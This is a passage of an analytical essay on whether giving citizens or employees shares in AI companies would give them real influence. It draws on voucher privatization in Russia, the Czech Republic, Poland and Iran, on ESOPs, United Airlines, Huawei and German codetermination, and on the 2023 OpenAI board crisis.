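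*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes a more specific offer, which the Financial Times reported in July. In early talks, Altman had suggested that OpenAI give the government 5 per cent of its shares. Anthropic, Google and Meta would give stakes of the same size, and a government fund would hold them all. The OpenAI stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. It wasn't clear that the other companies would agree, and Artvoice reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, 5 per cent would rarely be enough to elect a director, and an official would cast the votes.

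On 18 October, Anthropic made its own offer to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic hadn't yet published. The fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that Anthropic puts the total for public purposes at roughly 20 per cent of its shares, including the founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' donations.

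The size of the fund's stake could depend heavily on how the extra 2 per cent steps are calculated. Suppose Anthropic's value rose to ten times the baseline. If each step requires a 50 per cent rise from the previous step, the company would have passed five steps, and the fund could hold 15 per cent. If each step is 50 per cent of the original baseline, it would have passed 18, and the fund could hold 41 per cent. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic hadn't explained how it would calculate the steps or whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling. Under either method, the board can decide not to add anything.

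Even the first 5 per cent is less of a public stake than it sounds. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic would in effect be giving shares to itself. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company generally can't vote its own shares, including those held by a subsidiary it controls. The fund's shares therefore probably couldn't be voted until it passed them to someone else.

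When Anthropic announced the fund, it also hadn't disclosed who would run it, who could receive money or when. Unless the rules prevent it, the company could later change the fund's purpose, and the people it is meant to help would have no right to object. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. This stops the company from using the fund to gain influence, but it also stops the public from doing so.

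### The US stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with grants and other awards that it had promised Intel but not yet paid, so in effect it asked for shares in return for a subsidy. The stake was worth $67 billion by July 2026, according to Artvoice.

The shares are voting common stock, but the government agreed to be a passive owner. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company, which it can use only if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business.

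The stake has done extremely well as an investment, but it gives the government almost no leverage through its votes. The government got the shares by using leverage it already had over Intel. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and Intel was waiting for money that the government controlled. The government then gave up most of the leverage that the shares would have brought.

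### Do gifts buy protection from regulation?

Critics suspect that companies make these offers to avoid government interference. OpenAI held its talks as Washington was growing more worried about advanced models. According to Artvoice, the government had recently held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its best models. Artvoice reads the offer as a message to the government that OpenAI wants "a partner, not a regulator". Accepting the offer would also create the conflict of interest that Kalash warned about, between owning a company and regulating it.

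O'Keefe and colleagues partly concede the point about motives, listing protection from higher taxes and expropriation among a company's reasons to sign a windfall clause. They also consider the danger that signing will make a company feel free to behave badly elsewhere, but think this is a reason to keep up public pressure rather than reject the money.

A public stake would add little to the government's financial conflict of interest in regulating AI companies, because the government already taxes their profits. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so a safety rule that reduces OpenAI's taxable profits by $10 billion could cost the Treasury $2.1 billion. A 5 per cent stake would add a loss of about $0.4 billion, which is 5 per cent of the remaining $7.9 billion. Governments routinely regulate companies they tax. But when a rule hurts a company, its share price falls immediately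 and publicly, while lost tax revenue appears slowly and is hard to trace to any one rule. A president who has boasted about the value of the public's shares may therefore be reluctant to announce a rule that would halve it.

Defenders can also point out that a government can accept the 5 per cent and still regulate the companies. Equal stakes in the four leading companies would give it no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but would give it a reason to favour all four over a new competitor or a free model that anyone can download, since the public would have no stake in those.

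A gift of shares is more worrying when the company can decide later whether to give more. If a fund hopes that Anthropic's board will add another 2 per cent, the people who depend on the fund have a reason not to upset the board, which gives the company leverage over them. A government that takes shares by law doesn't have to please the company to keep them.

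## What happened when states gave citizens shares: voucher privatization

In the early 1990s, governments in the former communist countries of Europe already owned nearly all companies, so they didn't have to persuade them to give up shares. Several gave part of this property away through voucher privatization, in which citizens got certificates, free or for a small fee, that they could exchange for shares. Iran later gave more than half its people an interest in state companies. It was fairly easy to distribute stakes but much harder to keep them widely spread, and some people lost control of their companies without selling anything.

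### What the reformers hoped for

In *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) explain the reasoning behind the Russian programme, which they helped to design. They blamed the inefficiency of state companies on politicians, who subsidized companies to keep workers they didn't need because layoffs lost votes and could cause unrest. A private owner would lose profits by keeping those workers, so politicians would have to pay more to prevent layoffs. They also expected free shares to be popular at a time when other reforms were painful.

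The reformers also hoped that the new owners would become a political force against government interference. Shleifer and Vishny went further in *The Grabbing Hand* (1998), arguing that private owners would lobby for laws and courts to protect property, so a government could privatize first and build those institutions afterwards.

### Russia: a voucher for everyone

Between October 1992 and January 1993, almost all of Russia's 150 million people collected a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for a fee of 25 roubles, or about 5 cents. They could sell it, exchange it for shares in a private investment fund, or bid with it for shares in a company. Most bidders handed in their vouchers and received as many shares as these would buy at the auction's final price. In an average auction up to June 1993, about 5,300 vouchers bought 22 per cent of a company with some 1,300 employees, so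 one voucher bought roughly a 24,000th of the company.

Before each auction, the company's workers and managers chose one of three benefit packages. The first gave workers 25 per cent of the shares free, but without votes. The second let workers and managers buy 51 per cent, with votes, for 1.7 times the company's book value in July 1992, a price that inflation soon made very low. The third let managers buy up to 40 per cent, and almost nobody chose it. Insiders at 78 per cent of companies chose the second, so the public could bid only for a minority stake in those companies. Boycko and colleagues say the reformers conceded the majority option because they needed the supporters of worker ownership in parliament to help defeat the managers' lobby.

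In two surveys covering 55 privatized companies, insiders ended up with an average of 70 per cent of the shares in one and 61 per cent in the other, while outside investors held 14 and 19 per cent. Managers in the first survey owned only about 17 per cent, but they usually controlled the workers' votes too, sometimes by threatening to dismiss anyone who voted against them. Some managers rigged votes or refused to record share purchases. Others illegally changed the company's rules from one vote per share to one vote per shareholder, so an outsider who had bought a tenth of the company had no more votes than someone who owned one share.

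Because people could sell their vouchers, investors could buy them in bulk. The government auctioned 30 per cent of the truck maker ZIL, and seven investors bought nearly all of it. The auction valued the whole company, which had more than 100,000 employees, at about $16 million. At prices like these, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. Boycko and colleagues think bidders expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 per cent of the companies' value. The economist Robert Shiller, the discussant for their paper, found it hard to believe that investors were so pessimistic. But if investors were even half right, it was reasonable to sell a voucher for less than $10.

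When the programme ended in July 1994, 40 million Russians owned shares, according to the publisher's summary of Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's book *Privatizing Russia*. That was about a quarter of the population, although nearly everyone had received a voucher.

Control of the larger companies later became far more concentrated. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced the owners of about 1,700 large companies in 2003 and found that 22 business groups controlled about 40 per cent of the sample by both employment and sales. Besides vouchers, the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995 to 1997 contributed to this. Bankers lent the government money that it never intended to repay, and in return they kept shares in some of its most valuable companies, which they got very cheaply. But only five of the 22 groups gained from those auctions, so most of the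 concentration must have come about in other ways.

Managers had also been stealing from state companies before citizens received vouchers. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), a government adviser recalls that managers were already moving assets into their own private firms, and that he supported vouchers partly as a counterweight to the managers. On this evidence, broad ownership didn't cause the theft in Russia, but it did little to stop it.

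### The Czech Republic: points and investment funds

Czech adults could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about $35, roughly a week's wages. They could bid the points for shares over several rounds but weren't allowed to sell them. In the first round, in 1992, 100 points bought three shares in any company. If people asked for fewer shares than a company had on offer, they got the shares they asked for, and the rest went into the next round at a lower price. If they asked for far more, officials returned their points and raised the price. About 6 million Czechs, well over half the population, took part in each of two waves of bidding.

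Few Czech voucher holders could tell which of nearly a thousand companies were worth having. Hundreds of investment funds offered to choose for them in exchange for their points. The best known was Harvard Capital and Consulting, whose only connection with the university was that its founder, Viktor Kožený, had studied there. It promised people ten times their money after a year. Czechs gave funds about 70 per cent of their points in the first wave and more than 60 per cent in the second. Most of the largest funds belonged to banks in which the state still had big stakes.

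A ban on selling voucher points didn't keep control spread out, because people owned shares in a fund, the fund owned shares in companies, and the fund's managers voted those shares.

Those managers often had more to gain from stripping a company than from improving it. Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of a company, the most the law allowed, and pays its managers 2 per cent of its assets each year. If they make the company 10 million crowns more valuable, the fund gains 2 million and their annual fee rises by 40,000. But if they get the company to sell a building worth 20 million to their own private firm for 10 million, they gain 10 million immediately and lose only 40,000 a year in fees. The fund's investors bear a fifth of the company's loss, and the company's other shareholders bear the rest.

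Czechs called this tunnelling, as if the company's property had been carried out through a tunnel. *Tunneling* (Johnson et al., 2000) defines it as the transfer of assets and profits out of companies to those who control them, and finds that it can be legal even in rich countries. In one French case, a family that controlled a company set up another firm, which built a warehouse and leased it to the company. Minority shareholders sued, saying the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the company, but they lost because the company had a use for the warehouse. Johnson et al. think courts in common-law countries such as the United States are less likely to accept some of these transactions, because they look more closely at whether a deal was fair to the other shareholders.

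The Czech Republic didn't have an independent securities regulator until 1998. Kožený moved abroad, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in absentia of defrauding investors in the Harvard funds.

### Poland: funds designed by the state

The Polish government wanted each company to have at least one owner strong enough to supervise its managers, so it designed the funds itself. In 1995 it set up 15 National Investment Funds and hired professional managers, including Western banks, to run most of them. The funds received 60 per cent of the shares in each of 512 companies. Each company had one lead fund, which held 33 per cent, while the other 14 funds held about 2 per cent each. The state kept 25 per cent, and employees received 15 per cent free.

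Any adult could buy a certificate for 20 zlotys (about $8) and later exchange it for one share in each of the 15 funds. About 26 million people bought one, almost everyone eligible. Holders could also sell their certificates, which were trading at well over 100 zlotys within months, and most did. Banks and other financial investors bought enough certificates and fund shares to take control of the funds and, through them, the companies.

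Polish sellers did much better than most Russians, because they received several times what they had paid. The scheme worked quite well as a way to hand out a modest amount of money, but it left very few people with a say in the companies. Boycko and colleagues had rejected Polish-style funds for Russia partly because they feared that politicians would control them, but in Poland private investors bought control from the public.

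### Iran: shares without the votes

Iran's government began giving "justice shares" in state companies to poorer families in 2006. Each person could receive up to 20 million rials in shares, then about $2,200, and had ten years to repay, according to Euromoney's *The role of 'Justice' shares*. By 2019 more than 47 million people held justice shares, but because of legal and technical problems they still weren't direct shareholders and had received only meager dividends (Al-Monitor, 2019).

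Holders of Iran's Justice Shares couldn't sell them, so ownership stayed dispersed for about 14 years. But they also couldn't vote at company meetings. They belonged to local cooperatives, which owned provincial investment companies, and the Iranian Privatization Organization's *By law on the Justice Shares distribution* gave the shareholders' rights to those investment companies. The by-law also barred government bodies from continuing to manage the companies in proportion to the shares they had given away. Even so, millions of families had no practical way to influence the companies they owned on paper.

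In 2020 the government let people choose between holding the shares themselves and leaving them with the investment companies. Partway through the month allowed for the decision, the Financial Tribune reported that only about 10 million of the 49 million holders had asked for direct ownership. The shares were then worth about $18 billion, or some $370 per holder. Once the ban on trading ended, holders could sell up to 60 per cent of their shares. They sold 136 trillion rials' worth in the following months, less than 5 per cent of the earlier valuation, according to the Financial Tribune's *Justice Shares Worth $600m Sold*. This suggests that small owners don't always rush to sell, but an official quoted in the article said sales also depended on finding buyers.

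### Why owners may not want the rule of law

Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang*, used a model to examine the hope that private owners would demand secure property rights. In the model, each person who controls a company either builds it up or strips its assets. Those who build want the rule of law because they need courts to enforce their contracts and protect their investments, while those who strip assets oppose it because courts might stop them. The more people oppose the rule of law, the less likely it is to be established.

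Let x be the fraction of controllers who strip. In Hoff and Stiglitz's numerical example, the chance that the rule of law arrives is (1 − x)². Building is worth 1 if it arrives and 0.25 if it doesn't, so a builder can expect

0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − x)²

Stripping pays between 0 and 1, depending on how good a person is at it, and people are spread evenly over that range. Each person does whatever pays more.

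| Controllers expected to strip | Chance of the rule of law | Expected value of building | Controllers who would gain more by stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 1.00 | 0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 81 per cent | 0.86 | 14 per cent |
| 14 per cent | 74 per cent | 0.80 | 20 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 64 per cent | 0.73 | 27 per cent |
| 67 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.33 | 67 per cent |

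If everyone expects the others to build up their firms, nobody strips assets. But if people expect even a tenth to strip, 14 per cent will want to, and once others see this, 20 per cent will. The process stops only when two-thirds are stripping and the rule of law has a one-in-nine chance of being established. Even the strippers would have done better by building under secure law, but none of them could bring that about alone.

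With other numbers, a society in which most people build can be stable, so the model shows only that privatization may fail to produce demand for good law. It also leaves out small shareholders, since only people who control companies make choices in it. Small shareholders benefit from the rule of law, but a Russian with $10 worth of shares had little reason to spend a weekend campaigning for better courts, while a manager who was stripping a factory had a great deal to lose from them. The reformers were counting on owners to lobby for the rule of law, but the owners with the strongest motive to lobby often opposed it.

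In a 1999 survey that Hoff and Stiglitz cite, 73 per cent of firms in Russia, 55 per cent in the Czech Republic and 25 per cent in Poland weren't confident that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights. This fits their account, but three countries are too few to show that fast privatization was to blame. They also point to Russia's natural resources, which are easy to extract and sell abroad, and to its long experience of communism. Shleifer and Daniel Treisman had argued in 2003 that weak protection for investors is typical of middle-income democracies and was typical of the United States in parts of the nineteenth century. Hoff and Stiglitz doubt the American comparison, because legal historians describe property there as much more secure than it was in Russia.

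### Better companies and more support for reform?

Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues (2009) reviewed research on privatization in the former communist countries. In Central Europe, privatization mostly improved companies' performance, though sales to foreign owners improved it more. In Russia and other former Soviet republics, companies with new domestic owners did no better than state companies, or did worse. Concentrated ownership tended to improve performance more than dispersed ownership.

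That last finding is a problem for anyone who wants shares to give the public power. A large owner has an incentive to watch the managers that someone with a 24,000th of the company lacks, so governments that cared mainly about efficiency had good reason to let ownership become concentrated.

Vouchers may have won some political support. Boycko and colleagues found that in the April 1993 referendum President Yeltsin did better in regions that had privatized more, after allowing for income and the size of the urban population. They admit that regions keen on reform may have both privatized faster and voted for Yeltsin.

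*Mass Privatization, Distributive Politics, and Popular Support for Reform* (Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues, 1997) looked at individuals instead of regions, using a January 1996 survey of 1,459 Czechs. People who had recovered property confiscated by the communists were much more likely to support reform. So were people who had kept their voucher shares, but taking part in the scheme made little difference by itself. People who already liked markets may have been more likely to keep their shares, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the result suggests that if Meidner's plan in Sweden had given workers individual shares, it would have won lasting defenders only among those who kept them.

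Concentrated ownership can also turn people against the largest owners. Guriev and Rachinsky report in *Ownership concentration in Russian industry* that most Russians considered the tycoons' property rights illegitimate, which makes those rights easier for a government to attack.

### Shares that nobody can sell for cash

A government could try to keep ownership widely spread by permanently banning share sales. The American economist John Roemer designed an economy around this idea in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Each citizen would receive the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood and could use them only to buy shares, directly or through funds. People could swap shares in one company for shares in another and would receive dividends in ordinary money. But they couldn't sell their shares for money or leave them to their children, and the state would take the shares back when the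 owner died.

Roemer wanted to change what owners would choose as well as who got the profits. Suppose a product would raise a company's profits by $100 billion but do $600 worth of harm to each of 200 million adults. If they all own the company equally, each gains $500 and loses $600, so they are better off without the product. If 2 million people have bought everyone else's shares, each gains $50,000 and still loses only $600, so they will want to sell it. This is a strong argument for keeping AI companies widely owned, if small owners would vote against the extra profit.

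Under the ban, someone who needs an operation or wants to start a business can't use what may be their largest asset to pay for it. Companies can't raise money by selling shares to the public, so Roemer relied on banks, largely public ones, to lend to them and supervise their managers. This would give politicians a new way to interfere. Because owners can't leave their coupons to heirs, older people would want companies to pay out as much as possible, even by selling off machinery, and regulators would have to prevent this.

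People would also look for ways around the ban. A moneylender could pay someone $2,000 now for a promise to hand over every future dividend and vote as instructed. Courts could refuse to enforce the promise, but the people most likely to make it would be those who most needed the money, and the lender might have other ways of collecting. A law could instead let people raise cash by selling their dividends but not their votes, though they would then have less reason to care how well the company did. Neither rule would prevent what happened in the Czech Republic, where people handed their points to funds because choosing companies was difficult.

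### Are AI companies different?

The Russian experience is a poor guide to AI companies in several ways. Most of the privatized companies had old equipment and depended on subsidies. They had no share price when the auctions began and published little reliable information. Russians who kept their shares risked managers stealing the companies' assets. Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes accounts and has a public share price. Its shareholders can sue in Delaware if they suspect managers of enriching themselves. Owners of AI shares would have much better reasons to keep them than Russians did, and those who sold would probably get a fair price.

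Good investor protection doesn't keep ownership widely spread, though. In the 1980s the British government sold state companies such as British Telecom and British Gas to the public, often at a discount. The number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million to about 11 million by the early 1990s. But the portion of the stock market that individuals owned directly fell from 28 per cent in 1981 to about 20 per cent in 1990, as pension funds and other institutions bought more. Many new owners held shares in only one or two companies, and others quickly sold for a profit.

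The pressure to sell could be stronger if AI put many people out of work. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered was worth about $125 per American. Even a stake worth a hundred times as much wouldn't replace a year's pay, and someone who had lost a job might need to spend it within months. Better-off people could afford to keep their shares and buy more. A higher share price would add to the pressure to sell in one respect, because owners would give up more money by keeping shares just for the votes.

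Some of an AI company's assets could also be easier to tunnel than a factory. Hoff and Stiglitz argue that owners are more tempted to strip assets that are easy to move, such as oil and metals. A trained model is even easier to move, because a company can license it to another firm at a low price and keep its own copy. A Delaware court would probably look hard at such a deal if the controlling shareholder owned the other firm, but small shareholders would first have to find out about it and show that the price was too low. Showing that could be difficult for a new kind of product that few other companies sell.

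## Employee share ownership and board seats

Voucher holders were mostly strangers to one another and to the companies they partly owned. Employees know the business, meet every day and can often act through a union, so they should find it easier to use their shares. But they can also stop working, so when employee-owners get their way, their power may come from their shares, their board seats or the company's need for their labour.

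### How an American employee stock plan works

The most common scheme in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own shares. Employees usually pay nothing for them. *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (Blasi and Kruse, 2025) describes the typical case, in which a business owner retires and the plan buys the owner's shares with borrowed money. As the company repays the loan out of its earnings, the plan credits shares to each employee's account. Employees receive the market value of their shares when they retire or leave.

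Suppose a plan borrows $100 million to buy a whole company, and the company repays a tenth of the loan each year. After three years the employees' accounts contain 30 per cent of the shares. A trustee, whom the company's board normally appoints, holds the other 70 per cent and usually decides how to vote them.

Employees' voting rights over the shares in their employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) accounts depend on the type of company. Under the US Internal Revenue Code, employees of a listed company can direct the votes of those shares on every matter. A private company's plan only has to let them vote on a few large events, such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of nearly all the assets. It doesn't have to let them vote for directors, so the trustee can elect the board that chose the trustee. It also doesn't have to let them vote on a sale of the company's stock, according to *What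 voting rights do ESOP participants have?*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership, a nonprofit. The guide adds that employees who have voted on takeover offers in private companies have virtually always said yes, though the board and trustee had already decided that those offers were worth accepting.

When voting, the trustee must by law act in the interest of the plan's members. In 2014 the US Supreme Court interpreted the duties of people who run such plans as concerning financial benefits, such as retirement income. A trustee who turned down a high bid to save jobs would therefore be taking a legal risk.

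Employees therefore tend to have full voting rights in listed companies, where they own little, but few in private ones, where they own a lot. Blasi and Kruse report that ESOPs typically hold less than 2 per cent of a listed company, but own most or all of about 3,400 private ones. The 2023 figures in NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) work out at about $13,000 of employer stock per member in listed companies and $83,000 in private ones.

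If AI is going to replace the employees, the biggest problem is that their shares are bought out when they leave. Suppose a private company worth $100 million belongs entirely to its 1,000 employees, who have $100,000 each. AI then makes it possible to run the company with 100 people. The company borrows $90 million to buy out the 900 who leave, and its value, before subtracting that debt, rises to $300 million. The remaining 100 now own $210 million, or $2.1 million each. A fair valuation might have given the 900 some of the gain, but only if the valuer foresaw it. The 900 could have outvoted the others by nine to one, but employees have no legal right to vote on whether they are replaced.

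### United Airlines

In July 1994, employees of United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55 per cent of the company. According to *United Airlines* (1999), a case study, pilots and machinists took cuts of roughly 12 to 15 per cent and non-union staff 8.25 per cent. The cuts were to last six years, during which the company guaranteed employees' jobs. Flight attendants did not take part. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2002), the pilots had pushed for the plan, while other groups accepted it because they thought it might be the only way to save the airline.

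United Airlines employees got a majority of the shares but not of the board seats. Before the deal, Blasi told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that employees would have at most four of 12 or 13 seats, and that independent directors would hold the balance. Employees got three, according to NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership*. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann told the newspaper that the deal was a way to renegotiate labour contracts and not "a real shift in control".

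Hansmann underestimated the vetoes that came with the United deal, which let the unions block mergers and executive appointments. The unions had already picked Gerry Greenwald as the first chief executive under the new arrangement, according to Aviation Strategy's *United and the spirit of employee-ownership*. When he retired, they blocked his chosen successor and got their own candidate, as FlightGlobal reports. Workers also vetoed a proposed merger with US Airways in 1995, according to CBS News. This is good evidence that employee-owners can have leverage over a large company. But the unions had obtained the vetoes by offering cheaper labour to an airline that badly needed it, and 55 per cent of the shares without the vetoes would have given them much less leverage.

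On pay, the employees went back to using their labour as leverage. In 1997 the mechanics and then the pilots rejected new contracts within about a week of each other, amid resentment at executives' bonuses (The Christian Science Monitor's *Merits of Employee Ownership Tested at United*). In the summer of 2000, after the pay cuts had expired, many pilots refused overtime. United cancelled thousands of flights and agreed to large raises, and the machinists later won raises too. Pilots without shares could have done the same. Hansmann had also warned that employee ownership works best when workers have similar interests, and that United's pilots and machinists often saw each other as rivals.

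United went bankrupt in December 2002. Many analysts blamed the unions, but NCEO points to the weak economy and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which hurt nearly every airline. US Airways, where employees had no majority stake, had gone bankrupt four months earlier. United's employees still lost heavily because their wages and savings both depended on the same company. By the time the ESOP ended, their shares were worth a fraction of their original value. The unions were busy negotiating pay cuts and hardly protested the loss of their vetoes.

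### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, describes itself as almost entirely employee-owned, with about 1 per cent belonging to its founder, Ren Zhengfei. In *Who Owns Huawei?*, Balding and Clarke (2019) conclude that employees neither own nor control the company, but leave open who does.

Chinese law limits the number of shareholders that a company of Huawei's type can have, so a trade union committee holds nearly all the shares in its parent company. Employees instead have contracts that give them "a kind of virtual stock" and a share of the profits, according to The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?*. They can't sell this stock on a market, and most have to give it up for a payment when they leave.

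Huawei replies that the holders do have a say, because they elect a commission of representatives that elects the board. But Ren can veto some decisions, and the holders can't go to court as shareholders because the union committee is the shareholder. Balding and Clarke also suggested that Huawei might in effect be state-owned, since Chinese unions are public bodies. Clarke has since called this a hypothetical, and Huawei insisted that it is independent.

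Whatever the state's role, Huawei's employees have a larger financial stake than United's ever had and much less control. United's employees had independent unions that could ground the fleet and that wrote the vetoes into the deal. Huawei's employees receive their profits through a union that doesn't bargain with the company on their behalf.

### Board seats without shares

In Germany, workers can elect directors without owning any shares, a system called codetermination. German corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves the largest investments. Workers elect a third of the board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones. In the larger companies, the chair, who is generally a shareholder representative, can break ties.

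Companies with worker directors differ from those without them in size and much else, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) instead uses a change in German law. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the board seats. A last-minute political compromise then abolished the rule for companies incorporated from 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares stock corporations incorporated in the two years before that date with those incorporated in the two years after. It makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed, to account for any difference due only to age.

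After adjustment for the kinds of workers each company employed, companies with worker directors paid 0.4 to 2.3 per cent more than those without them. These estimates are too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, and they rule out an effect above about 4 per cent. Workers at companies with worker directors also did not receive a larger share of the value their companies produced.

The economists also looked at how pay varied with productivity. In companies without worker directors, 10 per cent more output per worker went with about 0.7 per cent higher pay. In companies with worker directors the figure was about 0.8 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The board seats didn't noticeably raise the workers' share of the surplus.

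Companies with worker directors had more fixed capital per worker, perhaps 50% more, although the estimates are very imprecise. Worker directors evidently didn't keep new machinery out. Some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers had more say, because they would expect workers to take part of the return. Lower investment could have hidden a gain in workers' bargaining power by shrinking the total to be shared.

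Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, give several reasons why board seats for workers have such small effects. Shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers, supervisory boards don't set wages directly, and worker directors tend to cooperate with the other side. Jäger and Schoefer found small positive effects on pay in Finland, and research on large French companies, where labour relations are more hostile than in Germany, has produced similar results.

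The German study suggests that board seats might do more for workers who already have power. The estimated pay gain was 2.8 to 4 per cent in industries where works councils are common, while the estimates for other industries were slightly negative. Works councils are bodies that employees elect to deal with matters such as working hours and dismissal procedures. All of these estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

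The study measured pay, job turnover and investment, mostly at small companies, so it doesn't show whether worker directors could influence which AI systems a company releases. These directors would at least learn about a plan to automate before their colleagues did, and workers who can still strike could make good use of that warning.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither employees nor investors had a vote over the board. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever also signed, although he was a director and, Fortune (2023)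 reported, was believed to have led the move against Altman.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The employees had reversed the board's most important decision in about four days. They didn't get everything, because one of the directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board and Altman didn't regain his own seat until March 2024.

They could do this partly because OpenAI couldn't have replaced nearly all its staff in a week, and partly because they acted together. They also had somewhere to go. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised positions for everyone, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers OpenAI depended on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher, as saying there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". If the talks had failed, the employees would have gone on doing much the same work elsewhere,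 and the board would have been left with an almost empty company.

That might not have moved this board. In their letter, the employees alleged that the directors had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit board that believed the company had become dangerous could rationally have let it collapse. But a collapse would have achieved little if 747 people continued their work at Microsoft, so the job offers also weakened the board's reason to hold out.

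The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also trying to bring Altman back. Many employees held stakes in OpenAI's profits and expected to sell some of them in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put that deal in doubt. The stakes may help explain why so many people signed, but they carried no votes, and the threat worked because OpenAI needed the signatories' labour.

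If AI systems could have done most of OpenAI's research, the employees would have lost their leverage over the board. The 23 people who hadn't signed the letter could have replaced the entire staff if each had used AI to do the work of 34, and the board could have ignored the letter. Microsoft would also have had much less reason to offer 770 jobs. Whoever controlled the models and computers would have gained power, and in 2023 Microsoft controlled many of the computers.

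Partial automation could increase the remaining employees' leverage for a while. If AI did nine-tenths of the work at a company of 770 people but couldn't continue without the 77 who understood the system, those 77 could stop everything by leaving. They would also find it easier to organize than all 770 would. The company would therefore have a strong motive to record what they knew and train AI systems to do the rest of the work.

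AI researchers may therefore currently have unusual leverage that they will later lose. They have no obligation to use it for anyone else. In 2023, OpenAI employees used theirs to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive.

### Owning the machine that replaces you

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman thinks workers should own the machines that replace them. In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), he asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn what they earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and gain free time. If someone else owns it, that person gets your income and you have to look for new work, probably at lower pay.

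Freeman says that unions used to win workers a share of rising productivity but have become weak in most rich countries. Governments could tax owners and redistribute the money, but he thinks budgets and politics are making this less likely. He therefore wants workers to earn a substantial part of their income from capital. He prefers employee ownership to other forms of capital ownership because companies that give workers a stake tend to perform better, and he cites the British retailer John Lewis and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain as examples.

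This is a good argument about income, but Freeman's title also claims that ownership brings power. United's vetoes partly support that claim. But people would get his preferred form of ownership through their jobs, which is a serious weakness in a plan for a world where AI has taken many of those jobs.

Workers who lose their jobs would normally lose their shares as well, as the 900 did in the earlier example. A plan could let them keep the shares and the votes, so that they share in the gains from their replacement and can vote out a board that treats them badly. But they would benefit only if their employer captured those gains. Suppose a call centre's employees own it, and its clients cancel their contracts and buy an AI service directly from a developer. The gains go to the developer's owners, while the employees lose their jobs and are left with shares in a company that has no customers.

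Outsourced workers have the opposite problem, because the company that uses their labour may do very well while they own none of it. Cleaners and data labellers at an AI company often work for a contractor, and an employee plan doesn't have to include another company's staff. As the shares become more valuable, existing employees and managers gain more from limiting the number of eligible people. Jäger and colleagues found no evidence that German companies with worker directors outsourced more, but this may not hold for share ownership, because a large block of valuable shares would cost shareholders far more than those board seats, which cost them very little.

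Employee ownership would give nothing to people who have never worked for a company that uses AI, or to children, unpaid carers and most people who are already retired. According to Blasi and Kruse, even among American employees, only about 18 per cent own any stock in the company they work for. If the benefits went to employees of AI developers, ownership would be extremely concentrated. A plan that held 10 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company with 5,000 employees would be worth $30 million per employee.

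*Ownership when AI robots do more of the work* (Freeman, 2018) argues that AI will benefit everyone only if citizens also own business more broadly, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds. This would include carers and call-centre workers, but as small investors in companies where they don't work. They could not withhold their labour from those companies, so any leverage they had would have to come from the votes attached to their shares.

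## Who controls a widely held AI company

Voting shares in an AI company give citizens leverage only if their votes can affect who runs it. The public can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), but a few people choose most or all of each company's directors. A few people also choose the directors of OpenAI, which hasn't gone public.

### How owners lose control

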